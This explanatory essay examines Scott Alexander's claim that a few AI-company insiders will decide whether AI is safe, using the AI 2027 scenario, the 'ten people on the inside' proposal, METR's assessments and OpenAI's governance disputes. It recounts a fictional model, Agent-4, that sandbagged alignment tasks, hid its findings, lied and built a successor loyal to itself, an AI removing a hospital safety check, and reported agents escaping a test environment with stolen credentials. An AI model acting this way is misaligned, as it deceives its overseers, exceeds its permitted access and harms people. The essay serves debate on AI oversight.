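# Scott Alexander's claim that a few company insiders will decide whether AI is safe

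## What Alexander wrote and the scenario behind it

Scott Alexander is an American blogger who writes about science, psychiatry and artificial intelligence (AI) on his site, Astral Codex Ten. In April 2025 he argued there that if AI advances fast enough, its safety will depend on people inside the companies that build it, and he asked whether safety-minded people should work for them. These are the few companies that make the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An insider is anyone who works for one of them or sits on its board.

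The idea came out of his work on *AI 2027* (2025), a forecast told as a story. The AI Futures Project, a small Berkeley nonprofit, published it that same month. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the nonprofit, worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024 and left because he thought the company was acting recklessly, according to The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). Kokotajlo wrote it with Eli Lifland, a forecaster; Thomas Larsen, who had run an AI policy group; Romeo Dean, then a Harvard student specializing in AI hardware; and Alexander. Alexander put in far fewer hours than the others. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he described himself as a part-time volunteer for writing and publicity and disclaimed credit for the forecast itself. Lifland recalled in AXRP's podcast episode *50* (2026) that Alexander rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them more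 engaging.

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which leads its rivals by three to nine months. In March 2027 OpenBrain has an AI that writes code better than its best engineers. By December it has superintelligence, an AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. Forecasters use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. The story's takeoff is fast because each generation of AI does the research that produces the next. OpenBrain's later models are misaligned, meaning they don't pursue the aims their developers intended, and people have less and less chance of noticing. The team wrote the story after about 25 tabletop exercises and with comments from more than 100 people.

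The team was unsure of the date. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians were later, and Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an "80th percentile" fast case, meaning that events had perhaps a one in five chance of moving that quickly. The team's *Q1 2026 timelines update* put real events at about 65% of the scenario's speed. Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding was around mid-2028, and Lifland's was around mid-2030. A later AI Futures Project update moved the estimates slightly earlier. For Alexander's claim, though, the length of the takeoff matters more than its starting date. If a one-year takeoff began in 2030 instead of 2027, outsiders would have more time to prepare, but they would still have only a year to react once it started.

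### The passage

Alexander published *My takeaways from AI 2027* (2025) on April 8, days after the scenario came out. He presented the takeaways as his own opinions, which the rest of the team did not necessarily share. One short entry is headed "Ten people on the inside," though Alexander never argues for the number ten. He borrowed the heading from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, whose *Ten people on the inside* (2025) imagined a few safety-minded employees at a company that mostly ignores the danger.

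Alexander writes on Astral Codex Ten that if things go as fast as they do in the scenario, there will be no time for a grassroots safety campaign, or even for safety legislation. That leaves the staff and leadership of the companies: "Whether or not the AI is safe will depend on company insiders." He calls this the impression he took from working on the story, and gives no probability or separate argument for it.

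He then names three groups of insiders. The chief executive, the board and the other leaders matter for how much they choose to prioritize safety. The alignment team, the employees whose job is to make a model pursue its developers' aims, matters for its skill. The rank and file matter for how much they "grumble/revolt" when their company seems to be acting irresponsibly. "Depend on" is much broader than "decide" here, because only the leaders decide anything in the ordinary sense. An alignment team can have its board's full support and still fail because the problem is too hard for it, and the rest of the staff can mainly make a bad decision harder for whoever makes it.

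Alexander allows in a parenthesis that the national security state could also object, but says "it doesn't seem like the sort of thing they would do." He means that security officials, once involved, probably wouldn't hold things up for the sake of safety. He still expects government to get involved. Elsewhere in the same post, he predicts intense pressure for it to step in once AI masters hacking, and he thinks AI companies will end up in the same category as uranium miners.

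The popular version of the claim, in which a few company leaders and government officials decide whether AI is safe, therefore adds the officials, whom Alexander all but dismisses, and drops the alignment team and the ordinary employees. It is closer to the scenario's summary page, where Kokotajlo and colleagues warn that a small group of company leaders and government officials will make pivotal decisions with little oversight. Alexander did predict in his earlier announcement post that power would by default pass to a "double-digit number of tech oligarchs and US executive branch members." But that prediction is about who holds power after alignment has succeeded, while "Ten people on the inside" is about whether it succeeds.

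Alexander then opposes the campaigns, new at the time, that urged safety-conscious people to quit AI companies. He is "tempted to push the opposite," that such people should join as fast as possible. He makes an exception for a genius who would massively accelerate capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. But he thinks someone who is replacement-level (about as good at the job as the person the company would hire instead) or only slightly better should join. He warns that "this claim has not been checked with smart people" and that readers should consult experts who have thought about it more before acting on it. He wanted to share it anyway, before the campaigners urging everyone to quit dominated the discussion. From its placement, the warning seems to cover the career advice and not the larger claim about who matters.

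Alexander ends the entry by describing what would be gained by involving anyone beyond the ten. His example is the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a given AI system will not cause serious harm in a given use. If companies published their safety cases, whether voluntarily or because they were required to, hundreds of people would examine their plans instead of tens. Any requirement to publish would presumably have to be in place before the takeoff, since he has just ruled out legislating during one.

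### From the purge to the vote

In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps its newest model, Agent-2, in house from January 2027. Only the immediate team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials and some Chinese spies know its full abilities. In February China steals the model. From then on, whenever anyone argues for caution, the reply is that the Chinese company DeepCent is close behind.

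The purge comes in May, when OpenBrain's contract with the Department of Defense requires everyone who works on its models to get a security clearance within two months. Most employees get theirs in time. The company sidelines or fires some non-Americans, people with suspect political views, and AI safety sympathizers, fearing that the sympathizers might blow the whistle. Losing these employees hurts the company only somewhat, because AI already does so much of the work. In July the trailing American companies call for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain, but they fail because it already has the President's support. By August the White House is wiretapping OpenBrain's employees to protect the company's secrets.

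In September, OpenBrain develops Agent-4, each copy of which is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about fifty times human thinking speed and makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Then evidence emerges that Agent-4 may be misaligned. Agent-3, an older system, finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks, which would be strange unless Agent-4 had been trying to do them badly. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity also keep flagging the topics of deception and AI takeover, sometimes during unrelated work. The human alignment researchers circulate a memo proposing to shelve Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3, which would help design a more transparent successor. Company leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind.

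In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. (Lifland told AXRP that this person had first quit, after the company chose to press on; the published story doesn't specify this.) The public is furious. Congress subpoenas executives, administration officials and members of the alignment team, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House, already nervous about the AI and OpenBrain's growing power, expands its contract with the company to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. It also considers replacing the chief executive but backs off after intense protests from company employees.

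The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that a slowdown would sacrifice America's lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and better monitoring but continues at almost full speed.

*AI 2027* splits into two endings at the committee's vote. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, a difference of two members' votes.

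After the first vote, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs disappear and ignores further urgent memos from the alignment team. Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to itself, and by 2030 an AI descended from it has killed almost everyone. After the second vote, OpenBrain cuts off the memory that copies of Agent-4 share and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. They question isolated copies, catch them in contradictory lies, and establish that Agent-4 was hiding its discoveries about how AI models work. OpenBrain shuts it down and replaces it with more transparent models. Humanity survives, and superintelligence is controlled by an enlarged committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

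### How far the plot bears the claim out

Alexander got his impression from this story, so the story can't count as independent evidence for it. Much of the impression does fit the story, though. Ten people settle the matter, and no movement or law settles it before they do. Congress achieves only subpoenas and, in the slowdown ending, some payments to displaced workers. The alignment team's skill matters as well. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, only about ten researchers inside OpenBrain's secret project have at least a year's experience of aligning superhuman systems, and the slowdown starts to work once outsiders have multiplied that expertise by five.

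The purge fits less well, because OpenBrain removes the kind of people Alexander would like to see join, five months before the vote and under a government contract. Some worried researchers do remain, or there would be no memo. But someone who followed his advice in 2025 could well have been removed before the vote. In the scenario, OpenBrain removes such people because they might do what the whistleblower later does.

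The leak also lets the public influence the committee. In the slowdown ending, the committee acts on "immense public pressure" as well as its members' own fears. The same leak and outcry precede the race ending, but there they don't sway the vote. Public pressure in this story can tip a divided committee but can't overrule it.

Alexander expects little from government officials, but in the scenario they help set up the committee, partly because misalignment frightens them, and they vote on it. The text doesn't break down the 6–4 splits by employer, so either of the two deciding votes could belong to a government employee. The rank and file win only one fight, to keep the chief executive in his job. Whatever their reasons, this differs from the revolt against an irresponsible company that Alexander hoped for.

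The team wrote the race ending first, because it seemed most plausible to them, and added the slowdown ending afterwards to show how people might stay in control. Lifland told AXRP that they spent a while looking for a good ending that would work even if two or three months of delay were too little to solve alignment, but could not write one that seemed realistic. They prefer the vote to slow down but don't recommend the path that follows it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the project called instead for an international deal and a verified slowdown, with development spread over "maybe a decade or so." That schedule would leave time for the campaigns and laws that Alexander's passage rules out.

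## Why so few people might decide, and what would add more

Alexander's claim depends on four conditions, only some of which he spells out. AI has to go from doing research at a human level to superintelligence in about a year. The companies have to keep their best models to themselves while that happens. Models that anyone can download have to be too weak to matter. And only a few people have to hold the legal power to tell a company what to do. If any of these conditions fails, more people can influence the outcome, though often without a formal vote.

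### A takeoff of about a year

Skeptics of a fast takeoff usually argue that the supply of chips would slow it down. They expect AI to improve a little, automate a little more of the economy (including chip factories), and use the new chips to improve again, over decades. Alexander replies on Astral Codex Ten that smarter researchers get more out of the chips they already have. He attributes about half of AI progress since 2020 to better algorithms. If AI made algorithmic research ten times faster while the supply of chips stood still, half of the old progress would stop and the other half would go ten times as fast, so overall progress would be five times the old rate.

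But algorithmic research needs chips too, because researchers have to run experiments to find out which ideas work. The *AI 2027* team asked AI researchers how much faster they would go with many AI helpers and no extra computing power, and most said somewhat faster. The one-year figure comes from compounding these modest gains. If each gain makes the next one harder to get, the gains may dwindle instead.

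Alexander himself is unsure that AI will advance this fast. In *My AI Opinions*, published on Astral Codex Ten in June 2026, he defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The next step, roughly the takeoff, is from AGI to AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gave a 25% chance that this would take less than one year, 50% less than four and 75% less than ten. By these odds, the condition "if things go this fast" had about a one in four chance of being met. He also admitted that he couldn't entirely follow Kokotajlo's argument for why a shortage of chips wouldn't slow the research down.

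Those odds may already be out of date. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published the results of eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI accounted for some 80% of the speedup. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the calculation includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. But METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

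Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) updated the AI Futures Project's forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now think a superhuman AI researcher, meaning one that a company would choose over the world's best human team working without AI, will probably arrive in 2027. They interpret METR's figures as showing a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive forecast had given a speedup that large by November less than a 4% chance. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the project's previous model. Forecasts that change this much in a year could easily change again. Still, Alexander wrote in June that he mostly deferred to the project's timelines, so his own have probably changed too.

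METR's finding supports the claim that AI speeds up AI research more strongly than the claim that the takeoff will last a year. Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, and nobody has observed anything like the fiftyfold pace that OpenBrain reaches in the scenario's September. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which superintelligence arrives in around a year, but that result depends on the assumption that software research can keep accelerating by itself, which the skeptics dispute.

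### One law and two takeoffs

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) is a fair test of how long a law takes, because it got through fairly quickly. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on January 7, 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 29, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, but Newsom vetoed it. The table shows how much of a takeoff would be over at each later step if the takeoff began on the day Wiener introduced a bill.

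| Step | Days since introduction | One-year takeoff | Five-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsom signs SB 53 | 265 | 73% over | 15% over |
| SB 53 takes effect | 359 | 98% over | 20% over |
| SB 53 takes effect, counting from SB 1047 | 694 | finished 11 months earlier | 38% over |

In the scenario, OpenBrain's AI overtakes its best engineers in March 2027. If a senator introduced such a bill on March 1, it would be signed around November 21, after the Oversight Committee has voted, and would take effect in late February 2028, about two months after superintelligence. In a five-year takeoff, the same bill would leave four years to enforce the law, find out what it missed and amend it. Alexander's remark that there won't be time for legislation is therefore about right for the scenario's timeline but wrong for a five-year takeoff.

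Even in the first case, it holds only for laws that nobody has prepared. Wiener added SB 53's main transparency rules in July 2025, and the governor signed them less than three months later, helped by the long argument over SB 1047. A frightened legislature with a bill already drafted could move quickly. Alexander gives a 50% chance that an AI disaster or near-disaster will scare people as much as the September 11 attacks or the start of the Covid pandemic did, while there is still time to stop a hostile AI.

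SB 53 is already in force, so California wouldn't need time to pass it. The law requires the largest developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and send it summaries of the risks they find in using their models internally. It also bars them from punishing certain whistleblowers. But it doesn't let any official halt a model, so in the scenario it might have alerted California to Agent-4 without giving the state any way to stop it.

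### Models that only insiders see

Alexander expects companies to release few new models during a takeoff, because they would rather use their computing power for research than for serving customers. The public would then be relying on old models to judge how dangerous AI is.

Something like this has already happened on a small scale. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that anyone looking only at Anthropic's public models could argue that the pace of progress hadn't changed, apart from one jump. That argument fails once METR's chart includes the internal models.

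Anthropic's public account was also less informative than its private one. In August the company reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR worked out 1.97 from one of the indicators. The two versions don't contradict each other, but readers of the public one couldn't tell how close the estimate was to 2. METR's reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

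Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the company's reason, which was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers." The reason is sensible, and it will apply more strongly as the race gets tighter. For now the secrecy is partial. Outsiders learned METR's conclusion within a week of its team finishing, but had to take much of it on trust.

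### Downloadable models as a check

If anyone could download a model nearly as good as the best one, thousands of independent researchers could study its flaws and use it to check the companies' claims. Alexander doubted in 2025 that open models would help, because the best ones were a year or two behind and he expected the takeoff to last only a year or two. He predicted that when the leading AIs passed human level, the open ones would be only somewhat better than the best models of 2025. He also expected pressure on companies such as Meta and DeepSeek to stop releasing models once AI became good at hacking.

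Even a much smaller gap between open models and the companies' public ones would weaken the premise less than it might seem, because the companies also keep some models to themselves. A gap of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. At OpenBrain's September pace, three months would bring about thirteen years' worth of algorithmic progress, so open models that lag by three months would be a decent check in a slow takeoff but close to useless in the scenario's last autumn. A smaller gap would also let more people build or misuse a dangerous system.

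### Who can tell a company what to do

Alexander doesn't discuss who appoints a company's leaders. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust's handful of trustees elect a majority of the board.

The premise that a few insiders will decide fits this company, at least. It is less clear whether having so few people decide is bad for safety, because shareholders who can't choose most of the board have less power either to stop the company from taking reckless risks or to demand that it take them for profit.

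The number of people who decide is also small in *AI 2027* because the scenario has one dominant American company. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) instead gives OpenBrain two American rivals a month behind it. More leaders make decisions that matter, and they don't all make the same ones. One company keeps its AI's reasoning readable for as long as it can. Another more than doubles the share of its computing power that goes to safety, from 4% to 9%. But each company has less room to be careful, because one that slows down falls behind the others.

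Outsiders do far more in this version. An AI removes a safety check from a hospital's medication software, and four intensive-care patients die. After protests, Congress passes a long-debated bill that makes the companies hand over their models for government testing. Later, after a leaked memo and a round of tests, the President orders OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4. An elected official therefore makes the decision that ten people make in *AI 2027*. This scenario is also fiction, and it assumes a somewhat more competent government response. But it shows that Alexander's conclusion depends on how many companies are in front and how officials behave, as well as on speed.

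Government officials can already question AI companies, but no American agency clearly has the job of deciding whether an unreleased model is safe enough to keep running, which is the question Alexander cares about. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into whether OpenAI had broken consumer-protection law. In January 2024 it ordered OpenAI, Anthropic and three other companies to hand over information about partnerships between AI developers and cloud providers. The commission can also punish a company for misleading customers about safety, under its power over unfair and deceptive business practices.

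### Letting more people in

Alexander hoped that published safety cases would bring in hundreds of readers. OpenAI has taken up half of this idea, the safety cases themselves. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. OpenAI called a safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubted that safety cases for AI could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases, along with a review before a model moves from research to staff use and from there to release.

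OpenAI has published its guidelines for safety cases, but it is unclear whether it will publish the cases themselves. A company can decide whether to continue a training run using a safety case that no outsider has seen. Having one person write the argument down and another review it may well improve the decision, but the readers would be the same tens of people as before.

Outside evaluators are a more certain addition, but a small one. METR sent Anthropic the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about fifteen employees. In November 2026, OpenAI announced a similar scheme with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organizations are to assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, under rules that cover disputes and the timing of publication.

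None of these evaluators can stop a company from doing anything. But when they publish, a few people with access can inform many others. After METR's report, the AI Futures Project called for an industry-wide pause, and Mowshowitz urged Congress to subpoena the unredacted version. Alexander partly overlooks this when he counts readers. Two or three people who see the real data and can talk about it may matter more than hundreds who read a document the company has edited. The redactions therefore limit METR's influence more than the size of its team does.

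Governments could require more disclosure. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* (October 2026), OpenAI asked them to set common transparency rules, support independent assessments and strengthen the public bodies that test models before deployment. If deployment means release to the public, such tests would come too late for a model like Agent-4, which OpenBrain uses only internally. The AI Futures Project has proposed verified disclosure of how companies divide their computing power. A sudden shift from serving customers to research could then warn outsiders that a takeoff had begun, even if they never saw the new model.

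The project's most ambitious idea is to avoid the one-year takeoff by delaying superintelligence until about 2040, as it proposes in its July 2026 plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Alexander wrote part of the plan but isn't listed as an author, and he explains how it would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and track down the existing ones. The project thinks they could find 98.5% of the existing chips. The chips would go into licensed data centers that each country's auditors could inspect. Companies would keep training models there, under a capability limit that both governments would raise together. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at AIs about as capable as the top human geniuses, which would work on alignment for years before anyone built anything smarter.

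The plan would involve a lot of people. Two governments would have inspectors in the data centers, and AIs from rival companies and countries would monitor each other's work. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights," the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outside groups could check their work. The plan doesn't extend the schedule indefinitely, because treaties tend to collapse and a country could secretly train a dangerous AI on the missing 1.5% of chips, which the project estimates would take more than a decade.

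Getting the agreement is the hard part. The plan assumes, by design, that America makes only good choices. Faster, Please!, a newsletter sympathetic to economic growth, found one of the plan's key premises plainly absurd. A month before the plan came out, Alexander gave a 15% chance that talks with China, if the United States started them right away, would produce a well-designed pause that satisfied both countries and most of the AI safety community. Timing is also a problem. The technology for monitoring the data centers would take one to two years to get ready, as long as the whole takeoff in *AI 2027*, so governments that wanted to use it would have to start building it before they were sure they needed it.

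## What safety-minded employees can do inside a company

Alexander took his heading from a January 2025 post by Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The post describes how to do safety work at an irresponsible company. Shlegeris wrote it because he worried that too much safety planning assumed a responsible company with a comfortable lead. Such a company would hold itself to something like a safety case, which he takes to mean less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of use, and less than 5% even if they try hard to get around the safeguards. He doubts that competition will leave room for that much caution. He imagines a company in a hurry, whose leaders claim to care about AI risk but don't take misalignment seriously, and which has ten employees who do take it seriously.

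The ten employees have some freedom, because people at startups can often act without asking anyone, but they have little political capital. Shlegeris writes that all they can do is make it easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them. Their safety measures therefore have to be cheap and ask almost nothing of colleagues, because the company will undo anything that makes someone else's work harder. They can make things as complicated as they like within their own team.

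Shlegeris gives safety-minded employees the same jobs that safety staff would have at a responsible company: putting safety measures in place, doing alignment research, and gathering evidence of danger that might change their bosses' minds. Anthropic's alignment researchers gathered evidence of danger by running tests in which AI models blackmailed a fictional executive. One of the team later told a journalist that the point was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A commenter on Shlegeris's post warns that a very irresponsible company might block this kind of research or stop its staff from publishing it.

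Shlegeris expects there to be many more worried people outside the company than inside it, and he wants those outside to prepare research that the ten insiders could easily adopt. He also suggests that if one careless company is well ahead, its more careful rivals should perhaps prioritize safety research the leader could use over reducing the risks from their own AIs.

### How much ten people could get

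If the company has about 1,000 researchers, an even split would give ten of them 1% of its computing power. Shlegeris imagines the ten with 3%. A commenter who seems to be Ryan Greenblatt, who developed many of the post's ideas with Shlegeris, says he persuaded Shlegeris to raise the figure to 3%. The ten might get more than an even share because some of what they want, such as training a model to give good forecasts and advice, is easy to justify on other grounds.

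A critic whom the others call Rohin, evidently Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, also starts at 1% of the company's computing power but lowers his estimate to about 0.3%. He argues that safety work needs less computing power than making models more capable. It should also be less useful to the company than the other researchers' current work, or they would already be doing it. At a company with a million AI chips, the ten employees would have 30,000 by Shlegeris's estimate and 3,000 by Shah's.

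Another commenter thinks 3% is probably more than OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023. OpenAI promised the team 20%, but only of the computing power it had secured by then, and for a project meant to last four years. Spread evenly, that is 5% of the 2023 supply each year, so 3% of the total supply would be more than that once the total had grown by more than two-thirds.

Shah gives the number little weight because he thinks people can do useful safety work with 0.3%. His main objection is that "approximately zero" useful measures leave colleagues' work untouched, since production systems are complicated and even finding out what you need to know means bothering other people. Someone defending the post answered that Shah was generalizing from Google, and that the ten would mostly deal with AI the company uses internally. Shah later allowed that some after-the-fact monitoring of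 internal use would cause only a little trouble. He also doubts that ten safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much. The defender conceded that at least some of them would need political savvy that is unusual in the field.

Another comment explains how a company could also shut the ten out without firing them. If it limits what teams tell each other, the ten can't examine risky work themselves and would need someone on each team to do it for them. The company might decide that people who worry about misalignment cause problems, and stop hiring them. Or, once AI does most of the work, its leaders might run the real project with a small trusted group that excludes the ten. *AI 2027* also takes this kind of risk seriously, since its scenario has OpenBrain purge its safety sympathizers. One reply says that information spreads poorly in any fast-moving organization of more than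 1,000 people unless someone works to prevent this. The first problem could therefore arise without anyone intending it, which makes it more likely.

*Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* extends the point about information with a thought experiment. Suppose that no employee would accept a 10% risk of human extinction, but that recognizing the risk requires knowing three facts. If three teams each know one of the facts and seldom talk to each other, nobody recognizes the risk. The thought experiment shows why counting worried employees is a poor way to measure their influence, though it isn't evidence about any real company.

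In Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, Shlegeris is "less into this theory of change" than when he proposed it. He still thinks that a few people using techniques that require little from the company could be an important source of safety, but he is now more interested in getting companies to give up more for safety. Ten people without political capital can't do that by themselves. They would have to persuade their leaders or find enough colleagues to pressure them.

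### Leaders and the board

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had about as much formal power as a safety advocate could ask for. It could fire the chief executive, and on November 17 it fired Sam Altman. The board said that he had not been consistently candid with it and that it remained committed to OpenAI's mission of making sure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Altman returned five days later. The vast majority of employees had threatened to quit unless he came back, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. The threat was credible because Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, had offered to hire them. Most of the board left, and more business-minded members replaced them.

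Platformer attributes the firing to governance, and a law firm's review for the new board concluded that concerns about product safety hadn't caused it, so this wasn't simply a fight between safety and profit. But it did test whether a board can overrule the rest of a company. The board lost to its own employees, who had help from an investor and whose equity would be worth millions if OpenAI did well commercially. Alexander hoped that the rank and file would revolt against an irresponsible company, but in the largest revolt so far, they sided with the chief executive and removed most of the board that supervised him.

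OpenAI's leaders have since paused work on their own models twice. In July 2026 the company revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing ground. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the agents used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub for AI developers, and get information they needed for a task. According to Axios, on August 18 OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning. From September 20 to October 1, it paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access. Since then, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training has run without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

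The September pause is good evidence that leaders can stop a dangerous project quickly without waiting for a law. An incident prompted it, and it is unclear how much employees had pushed for a pause. It also sacrificed fairly little progress. At the pace OpenBrain reaches in the scenario's September, a pause of the same length would mean losing more than a year and a half of algorithmic progress. Leaders who accepted the smaller loss might well refuse one that large.

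### The alignment team

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in July 2023, led by Jan Leike and co-founder Ilya Sutskever. The team had four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people, and OpenAI said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to this. By the end of May 2024, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had dissolved the team. Leike wrote as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI later said it had meant the 20% for safety work across the company and was keeping its promise. But it had announced the figure along with the team, and people inside and outside the company had taken it to be the team's budget.

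Sutskever had also backed the firing of Altman at first, which can't have helped the team he led. Altman soon announced that he would lead a new Safety and Security Committee. *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* (Morris, 2024) describes it as a team with the same charge as the old one, but its task was to make recommendations to the board, which doesn't replace a research program. Superalignment had a public promise and a co-founder in charge, and it still ran short of resources. If a favored team fared that badly, Shah's 0.3% for ten people nobody much wants seems more realistic than Shlegeris's 3%.

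The team's end is also relevant to whether insiders can gather evidence and make it public. In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of artificial general intelligence faced a "chilling effect." He said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish. OpenAI didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment.

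Two years later, around October 1, 2026, OpenAI fired three safety employees. Tomek Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get several companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable. Jasmine Wang co-led the program on safety cases. OpenAI said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out." It told Forlini (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026) that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics.

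All three deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it fired him for the way he communicated with METR, which was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She says she had been using that access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not. Their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, adds that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes. Balesni says he coordinated with board members and top executives and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. All three also deny leaking a story about a new OpenAI model that might be harder to monitor.

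The accounts conflict over motive, but both could be partly true. People can break rules while doing valuable safety work, and Korbak and colleagues say that the rules for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time." Without OpenAI's findings, outsiders can't tell whether the breaches were serious. The case shows a weakness in Shlegeris's plan. His ten people need outside help, but anyone who works closely with outsiders handles information the company considers sensitive, so a company that wants to get rid of such a person can usually find a reason.

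The three asked OpenAI to let outside auditors work inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to set clear rules for working with outsiders. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. So far it hasn't, and METR is one of the four organizations in the assessment scheme that OpenAI announced in November. But Altman had publicly promised evaluators employee-like access on September 12, before the firings, so at most the letter made that promise harder to drop.

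### The rest of the staff

Shlegeris thinks that a threat to quit is the cleanest way for employees to bargain over safety. They know what to ask for, and because they work there, they can check whether they got it. Vaguer discontent is less useful. According to Redwood Research's post, a company that is only responding to criticism from staff who haven't thought much about safety will do whatever most easily appeases them.

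The 2023 letter shows how strong such a threat can be. Nearly everyone at OpenAI signed it, anyone could check whether its demands were met, and the signers had jobs waiting at another company. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on Superalignment, refused to sign. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* gives Aschenbrenner's side, which includes a memo he wrote about security, and notes that OpenAI had not responded to it.

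That many employees have never backed a threat over safety. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which VentureBeat printed in full. They wanted companies to stop using contracts to silence criticism about risk, to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. OpenAI responded by pointing to an anonymous "integrity hotline" and its new safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). It had made the clearest concession before the letter appeared, when it said it was removing some of the harsher terms from its agreements because Vox had reported on them the month before.

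Platformer found the letter short on detail. Kokotajlo, one of its organizers, made only one specific complaint to the *New York Times*: some employees believed that Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. The signers may have said so little because their contracts restricted what they could say, and those restrictions were part of their complaint.

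The letter got politicians' attention. That summer, Senator Schatz's office wrote to OpenAI to ask about its policies on retaliation and whether it would let government agencies test its next model before release. Senator Warren and Representative Trahan asked about its protections for whistleblowers to judge whether the federal government needed to intervene. Legal protection came from California instead, when SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

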